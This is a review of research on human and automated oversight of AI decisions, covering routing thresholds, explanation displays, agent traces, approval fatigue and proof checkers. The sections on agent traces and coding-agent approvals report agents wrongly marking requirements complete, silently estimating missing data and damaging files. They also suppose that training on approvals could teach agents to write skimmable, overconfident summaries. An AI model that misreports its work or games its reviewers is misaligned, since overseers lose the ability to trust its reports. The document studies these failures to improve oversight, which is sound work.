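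The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses threshold routing for safety data. Its software assigns codes to descriptions of workplace injuries, such as the worker's occupation and the type of injury, when its confidence is high enough. The Bureau chose the threshold by comparing the resulting codes with a reference set and looking for the best overall quality. It also advises holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the software.

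The share of work left for people can change quickly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, the software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, 90% in 2019 and 65% in 2020. The share left for people rose from 10% to 35% between 2019 and 2020.

A confidence score does not measure the consequences of a mistake. A 1% chance of a mistake that costs $1 million has an expected loss of $10,000, while a 30% chance of a $1,000 mistake has an expected loss of $300. A confidence threshold would send the second case to a person and automate the first.

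Double review suits decisions where a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose 80 of the confident decisions clear alarms that could be early signs of an explosion. At 99% accuracy, the software would wrongly clear about one of them, while a person with 85% accuracy, deciding alone, would get about 12 wrong. It is better to keep the software and let either of two reviewers block a clearance. If both reviewers have 85% accuracy and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a wrong clearance only about 2% of the time. They will also hold up about 22 correct clearances, but that delay is worth accepting to avoid an explosion. If the two reviewers rely on the same faulty gauge, the second adds much less protection.

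### A fact-checking experiment

In the example, people should decide whenever the software's confidence is below 85%. In practice, people's accuracy varies with the case and with what the software tells them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) measures this variation and uses it to design a routing rule.

Their method rests on a function, V(x). Here x is a calibrated AI estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees this estimate classifies the statement correctly. The AI alone is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). For example, if it gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, answering "false" is right 80% of the time. The best rule is then to automate a case when

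max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to send it to a person. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI on average, because they could always copy its answer. Automation improves accuracy here only if people weigh the evidence badly.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the US each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of a larger prize.

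Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better by copying the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested them on new participants in September 2024.

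| Statements people decided | AI estimate shown for each statement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain ones only | Yes | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Uncertain ones only | No | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| All | Yes | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| All | Rounded to one of three values | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| All | No | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Automating the statements where the AI was confident and sending the rest to people worked best, beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points. It also cut the average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20, because people spent no time on the automated statements. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because an estimate near 50% gives them little information.

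All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the result. An organisation that knows which of its past decisions were right could therefore use them to estimate V(x) and compare many routing rules without testing each one. This is realistic for alarms but not for complete hazard analyses.

The researchers also estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, it judged 86.4% of 5,000 statements correctly by itself. The best routing rule would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to about 86.7%. If people saw the new model's estimates and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

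These are predictions based on how people behaved in 2024. The reference answers also contain mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers, so the model's score is probably too low.

People had little to add on this task because the model could search the same web they could. But an engineer who can walk to the tank and look at the gas valve has information the software may lack.

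### Why people gave the AI too little weight

The fact-checkers' main problem was too much faith in their own research. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. To separate this overconfidence from distrust of the AI, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the two sources. In a simple version of the model, for a task where half of the statements are true,

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b × ln[x/(1 − x)] + c × ln[s/(1 − s)]

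Here s is the probability that a person's own evidence supports, x is the AI's estimate and p is the person's final answer. If the two sources are independent, the weight on the AI's estimate (b) and the weight on the person's own evidence (c) should both be 1. The fact-checkers had b = 0.8 and c = 1.6, so they gave the AI slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. The earlier study of radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found b = 0.26 and c = 0.87, so the radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight but gave the AI far too little.

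Suppose a person's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI's estimate is 80%. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so the best answer is "true". The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both groups would answer "false", though for different reasons.

Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may misjudge their own abilities but trust outside advice. If so, an engineer might benefit most from seeing the AI's track record, and a new recruit from seeing their own.

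These results are compatible with the evidence for automation bias, because people can search too little and still trust what they find too much. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%, which resembles automation bias. They then gave too much weight to the evidence they had. Spending less effort made that evidence only modestly worse.

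Experiments with planted errors also use a different standard. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. If the person cannot tell when the AI is wrong, always following it is the best policy, yet someone who did so would score zero on a test containing only the AI's mistakes. A lower score on wrong advice therefore does not by itself prove over-reliance. The Greek teachers' deference is better evidence of it because their checklist showed that the suggested mark was wrong. Reviewers may therefore follow an AI too readily in some cases and too rarely in others, which an average weight such as b would hide.

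### Routing in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, in 105,915 women having routine screening. Two radiologists normally read each examination. In the AI group, software scored examinations from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Only examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, which means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or roughly 45% fewer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the measured reduction as 44.2% and reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

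*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. It counts interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years, because finding more cancers at screening does not show whether single reading missed others. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole confidence interval is below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as a limit. However, it includes an 18% increase, so the result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

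Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with the same rate of false alarms in both. About two-thirds of the 6.7-point difference would have appeared even with no change in interval cancers, because screening detected more cancers in the AI group. Some of those extra cancers might never have caused harm.

The trial cannot separate the benefit of routing from the benefit of marking suspicious areas. It also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. Gommers said the results do not support replacing health professionals.

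A Spanish trial went further and tested a rule under which no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*). All 31,301 women also had the usual double reading, so the researchers could see what the rule missed. The rule reduced readings by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But it increased the number of women recalled for further tests by 14.8%, which failed the trial's standard.

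OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations. The usual readers found cancer in 11 of them (about 1 in 1,800). Nine of the 11 were tomosynthesis examinations, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image. The AI rule found 30 more cancers overall (228 compared with 198), so a hospital that looked only at the total would not notice these misses.

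Sending a case for a better test may help more than sending it to another reader. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a Swedish trial in which software identified 1,315 women as high-risk although their mammograms looked clear. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 of the women without an extra MRI scan had a cancer that appeared between screenings, exceeded 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes. Among those who had the scan, the figure was 4.8.

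The trial shows the value of MRI for these women, but it doesn't show that the software chose them better than another method would have. In the water tank example, the pressure gauge corresponds to the MRI scan.

### Checking food-benefit payments

Routing can also direct reviewers to people's mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of those benefits. Experienced staff can check caseworkers' calculations before the state pays, but they don't have time to check every detail of every case.

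Chohlas-Wood compared two ways of directing reviewers. A statistical model can rank cases by the risk of an error, but not show where the error is. A language model could flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. When the two are combined, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

The simulation used 2024 records from 48 states and the District of Columbia. Error rates were at least 6% in 27 of these jurisdictions. The combined arrangement brought 26 of the 27 below the limit, compared with 25 for risk ranking and 19 for flags alone. Where the combined arrangement and risk ranking both succeeded, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

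Much of the saving follows from the assumptions, since no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags point to real errors, that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors, which works out at about 8 minutes per correction. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and succeeds half of the time, so each correction would take about 20 minutes even if every part checked contained an error. The combined arrangement remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time, but only a trial with real files can show how good the flags would be.

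Like AI-drafted hazard analyses, AI flags can leave problems out. Software can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned if nothing in the file reveals it. In the Massachusetts simulation, the state was still above 6% after the flags had caught every error they could detect. The combined arrangement compensates by searching unflagged cases, but flagged cases get no further search, so a reviewer could correct a wage and miss a second job. Likewise, an engineer who checks only the low-confidence rows of a hazard analysis would miss an unlisted hazard, because it has no confidence score.

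### When is routing unsafe?

Using a model's confidence scores to decide which answers a person should check is unsafe when the scores are poorly calibrated. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister by topic, with eight versions of the instructions. Accuracy was 68% to 70% with every version. Flagging every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review would have flagged 41.0% of the answers in one version and 0.9% in another. In the version with the fewest flags, the unflagged answers were only 68.7% accurate.

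Part of the problem was that Yorke's procedure could take the score from a point before the model had given its final answer. A company could easily make the same mistake, so it should test its scores against known answers before using them for routing. Agreement between several versions can't replace this test, because on 191 questions all eight versions gave the same answer and it differed from the human label.

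Scores can also be right on average but wrong for one group. In the worked example, suppose 200 of the 8,000 confident decisions concern a new type of sensor, and the software gets 50 of them wrong but makes only 30 errors in the other 7,800. All 8,000 decisions together are still 99% accurate. A random audit of 400 would include about 10 decisions about the new sensor and find two or three errors, too few to stand out. Auditing each sensor type separately would reveal the problem, and sending all 200 decisions to people would reduce the errors from 50 to 30.

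A threshold that worked well can stop working when conditions change. An alarm from outside the range in which developers tested the software should go to a person, however high the confidence. Improving the software can also change which cases a threshold selects. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of a mammography program gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so a hospital that kept its old cut-off would send a different set of women to double reading. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so a rule like MASAI's would have sent more than half of those to a single reader.

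Rare catastrophic errors are the hardest to guard against by sampling. If one of the 8,000 confident decisions would cause an explosion, an audit of 400 has only a 5% chance of including it. Even an audit that finds no errors leaves a lot of doubt. The highest error rate r that would still produce a clean audit 5% of the time is given by

(1 − r)^400 = 0.05

which makes r about 0.75%, or 60 errors in 8,000 decisions. A clean audit is therefore not enough to justify automating decisions where a single mistake could kill someone. People should review every such decision, but because they will seldom find an error, they may become less vigilant. The tank also needs a relief valve that opens whatever the software and the reviewer decide.

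## Which displays and explanations help a reviewer find errors?

For the tank alarm, the reviewer's screen might show only the label "sensor fault", or it might also include a confidence figure, the signals that most influenced the label, a paragraph of reasons, or a link to the pressure log. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A link to the pressure log lets the operator check the label by comparing two readings, but a paragraph of reasons may not provide any way to check it, even if it is well written.

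### Confidence figures and warnings

A confidence figure can come from the probability a classifier calculates for each category, from a language model's rating of an answer, or from the system's record on past cases. It gives the reviewer nothing to verify, though a well-calibrated one can show which outputs deserve more effort.

The best evidence that such signals can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of 72 trained physicians mentioned earlier. It was set up like the Pakistani trial, except that ChatGPT-5.1 made the recommendations and every physician received planted errors in three of the six cases. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

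Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself produced the confidence ratings. The light was red if their average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 80% would average 87% and turn the light red.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The confidence interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The models may also be better at detecting an error inserted into a good answer than a mistake they would all make themselves.

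A general disclaimer seems to do much less. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on medical students in a randomised trial and found that it failed. A more specific warning worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where 175 students classified tissue images for an imaginary disease. Students picked up less of the AI's bias when they were told how often it was wrong. A tank operator would probably benefit more from reading "wrong in 1 of 20 alarms last year" than from a permanent notice that the software can make mistakes.

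### Highlighted features

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system's output. One way to produce it is to calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output. Software that sorts alarms could similarly show how much weight it gave each signal.

The reviewer can then check whether the system used relevant information. If the label "sensor fault" depended heavily on the sensor's age and hardly at all on the pressure gauge, the operator has good reason to check the gauge. But a system can use the right information and still misinterpret it, so a sensible-looking map does not mean the answer is correct.

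The best-known test of heat maps took place mostly before ChatGPT existed. From April 2022 to January 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the causes of patients' breathing failure from case notes and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

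| AI predictions | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The maps did contain useful clues. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map could have rejected the prediction, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

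Smaller studies have found little additional benefit from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. It reached 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a more encouraging result, though with large uncertainty. When a tool for recognising genetic syndromes was wrong, users' confidence fell slightly more if they could see which parts of the face it had used. Lower confidence helps only if it leads to another check.

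### Written reasons

A language model can write a justification for almost any answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that the model writes from the information it has, which doesn't include whether its answer is right. Its reasons therefore tend to be equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong.

Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Once a reviewer has read a convincing explanation,

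odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(convincing explanation | right) / P(convincing explanation | wrong)

Suppose the AI is right 73% of the time. If 80% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones came with a convincing explanation, reading one would multiply the odds that the answer is right by four, from 2.7:1 to 10.8:1, raising the probability to 92%. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a convincing explanation, reading one leaves the probability at 73%.

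Khanna and colleagues tested how people respond to these explanations. They gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing problems each, with five possible drugs per problem. The students first assigned a probability to each drug, then revised their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, while others also saw the reasons for it.

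The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The average effect was positive:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If these two effects stayed the same and the AI were right 95% of the time, the average gain would rise to 5.7 points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations worked well, even though they made its staff worse at rejecting wrong advice.

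Showing probabilities as well did not protect the students. Adding reasons to wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI gave its top two choices with probabilities, and by 3.1 points when it named one drug. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt that a figure such as 70% should create.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to check a conclusion from the reasons given for it. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70% chance of being the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation included the patient's correct cholesterol and triglyceride levels and a claim that a drug of atorvastatin's type should take priority. A student could check the levels against the case notes in seconds and still not know whether that claim was right.

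In a smaller trial, misleading explanations significantly lowered medical students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on patient cases, according to the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Their confidence was not a reliable guide to whether their answers were right. With so few students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from correct explanations.

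AI explanations may be less likely to mislead experienced clinicians than lay people. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an August 2026 study of skin-disease diagnosis that compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by similar images, heat maps or written reasons. Written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Primary care clinicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, and they did best with the prediction alone. Orson Xu, the lead author, suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. However, the two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

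The strongest evidence for written reasons comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its answer.

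Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning may have benefited mainly from better answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but the study's other results give little support for that. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. That one extra case could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the detailed reasoning.

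The same experiment tested a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though such a list resembles normal medical practice and should encourage people to consider alternatives. The list may have made them less critical, although GPT-4 did not make its mistakes on the same cases in every format.

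### Links to sources

A source link takes the reviewer from a claim to the passage that should support it. Lawyers can use such links to check AI summaries of depositions, the written records of sworn testimony given before a trial. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype set up with nine transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines each.

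A language model extracts individual facts from the transcript and records the page and line numbers for each. The software compares these facts with the summary and marks each one as fully present, partly present or missing. It also grades the summary's citations. The lawyer can click on a citation to jump to the testimony. The lawyer decides which corrections to make.

In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony supports the amount but does not mention life insurance. A lawyer could find the error by reading a few lines instead of searching the whole transcript. The prototype marks the citation as "insufficient", but also as "accurate" and "covered", so someone who skims the labels might still miss the error.

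The list of missing facts is especially useful because ordinary links cannot show what the summary left out. But a language model also writes that list, so any fact it overlooks in the transcript will not be on it. The summary can at least leave out only facts that are in the transcript, whereas there is no such limit on what a hazard analysis can leave out.

Farzi and colleagues have not tested whether lawyers find more errors with the prototype. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. The experts may have verified the summaries more efficiently, or they may have checked less.

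*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that AI tools for medical device safety documents produce "source-linked safety items" instead of free text. Each item would contain one statement, its evidence and assumptions, the results of any checks, and an expert's recorded decision. For an infusion pump, the statement might be that the pump detects a blocked line too late, with links to the alarm requirement and the test report. If the manufacturer later changed that requirement, the software could find the affected items and send them back to an expert for approval.

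Few existing tools seem to work this way. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on using language models for safety engineering and found that 38 relied mainly on prompts, 15 on retrieving documents, and 8 on structured databases of components, failures and causes. The proposed framework is untested. The researchers plan to measure how many unsupported claims it produces and how much effort it takes to review its output, using device cases that are unlikely to be in the models' training data.

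Stein also recommends linking every AI finding in a nuclear safety review to the document or requirement behind it. This would help an organisation notice when many findings share a mistake, such as reliance on an outdated standard. A reviewer checking findings one at a time could miss that kind of mistake.

Links work best for claims that a reviewer can check against a document. In the Idaho reactor draft, a reviewer could have caught the incorrect leak-rate limit by opening the design document. A link can't settle whether a worker would have time to escape from a ruptured tank, because that requires judgment. A link can also lead to a real passage about a different reactor.

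### Traces of an agent's steps

An AI agent may visit dozens of web pages before giving an answer. Its trace can contain a plan, every action, periodic summaries and screenshots, which in principle let a reviewer find the exact step that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

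In the first study, participants often missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Participants also complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

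The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a "citation" display linked a written summary to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with about six and a half with the others. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

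Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer. For example, an agent could sensibly plan to check a tank's drawing, maintenance log and alarm history, then open the log for a different tank, and a flowchart would still show all three steps as completed.

For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the original one. The published averages imply the following counts:

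| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught 54% of the errors with either display. Their overall accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new one. The difference was two judgments out of 48, both on answers that contained no error. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but they were more confident when they missed one. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

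The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. They acknowledge that these ticks may have reassured people. A checklist written by software could contain further mistakes. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the redesign's benefit.

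### Is cheaper checking enough?

Fok's principle explains many of these results. The heat maps and written reasons seldom gave people a quick way to test the answer, and they did little to help them catch errors. Source links do offer a quick test. Invented figures for a hazard analysis with 60 entries, 3 of them wrong, show how much this could matter:

| Method | Time per entry | Total time | Chance of catching each error | Errors caught |
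|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the analysis of each entry | 30 minutes | 30 hours | 85% | 2.55 |
| Open the linked source | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 60% | 1.8 |

Opening the links catches about seven times as many errors per hour as redoing the work, but redoing the work catches more in total. An engineer could open every link and then redo only the entries where a mistake could kill someone. That would leave many hours to search for missing hazards, unless a manager shortens the schedule.

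But people may not use a check well even when it is easy. The Greek teachers left much of the error in the suggested mark uncorrected, even though their checklist revealed it. The redesigned trace apparently saved time without raising the share of errors caught. People also tend to check whatever is easiest. In the trace study, participants often confirmed the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere.

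The traffic-light trial shows that a display can also help without making verification easier. A red light contains no evidence about the patient, but it gives the physician a reason to spend more effort on that case. The principle is therefore too narrow if it leaves out signals that direct attention. Such signals could complement source links by showing reviewers where to look before they use the links to compare the output with its sources.

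Khanna and colleagues propose withholding explanations when they are likely to mislead. They estimate that always showing explanations achieves 52% of the best possible benefit, while showing them only when the AI is especially confident achieves 70%. These figures come from calculations based on their experiment, and nobody has tested the policy in a hospital. A safety engineer could not leave the explanations out of a hazard analysis, because later reviewers need to know why the team accepted each risk. The tool could instead hide its explanations until the engineer has recorded a first judgment.

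The most promising displays for finding missing hazards show what the AI assumed and what it could not find. Participants in the trace studies valued the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. In the aquarium task, one assumption was that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. For the water tank, the tool could list "assumes that the relief valve is always open" and "no maintenance procedure supplied". An engineer can question either line in a few seconds, and either could lead them to the hazard of a worker shutting the valve and forgetting to reopen it. However, the tool can list only the assumptions it identifies, so a short list does not show that the analysis is complete.

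## Can other software do the checking?

Even a good display needs someone to read it, and AI agents can work faster than people can read. A coding agent, which writes and runs software, usually asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, so its user may face hundreds of requests in one session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software does not get tired, so it is an obvious candidate for some of the checking.

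### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't measure how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

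Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. The results also leave out how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked, but the gap is still very large.

Many approval requests are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

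Reading the finished code does not make up for careless approvals, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust.

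People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something else, but the difference suggests that people would check more carefully if they were asked to review fewer, larger decisions.

### Does overseeing agents erode the ability to oversee them?

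Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging each step, following the plan and anticipating harm. The volume of material pushes them towards quick approvals, so they get less practice at weighing evidence and become less able to judge later steps.

Training could make careful review even less likely. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approval counts as much as a careful one. An agent trained on these approvals could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

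Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. They also expect agents to change too quickly for people to keep up. In their view, better explanations and logs help but do not solve the problem, because these still depend on the reader's judgment and cannot fix an overlong shift. Others expect better training to make AI systems reliable enough to need no oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated this and that training on users' preferences relies on the same worn-down judgment.

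The evidence for fatigue within a session is much stronger than the evidence for a lasting loss of ability, which comes partly from self-reports and early studies of brain activity. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss. The training loop is plausible but untested. There is also some evidence that users adapt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have learned where to focus their attention.

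Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, letting software check whatever needs no judgment. How much this reduces the reviewer's work depends on what each kind of check can establish.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Engineers can use one to show that, for every possible input, software meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the software must guarantee. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that this suits AI well. A model can propose a proof, and nobody has to trust the model because the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

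For the water tank, the specification might be "the controller commands the gas valve to close whenever the temperature reading exceeds 80°C". A proof would show that the software does this for every possible sequence of inputs, which no amount of testing could show. But it would not show that the valve closes when commanded or that the sensor is placed where the water is hot.

A specification can also require too little. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 small programs that pass verification even though their formal specifications don't match the written requirements. The problem also arises in industry. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes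 that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the specification many times to make it match the behaviour they intended.

Amster and colleagues built a tool to catch such mismatches. One AI model translates the formal specification into plain English without access to the original requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. If the first model had just read "sort a list", it would tend to describe the specification as sorting a list even when it specified something else. An engineer who reads an AI draft before forming their own view faces a similar problem.

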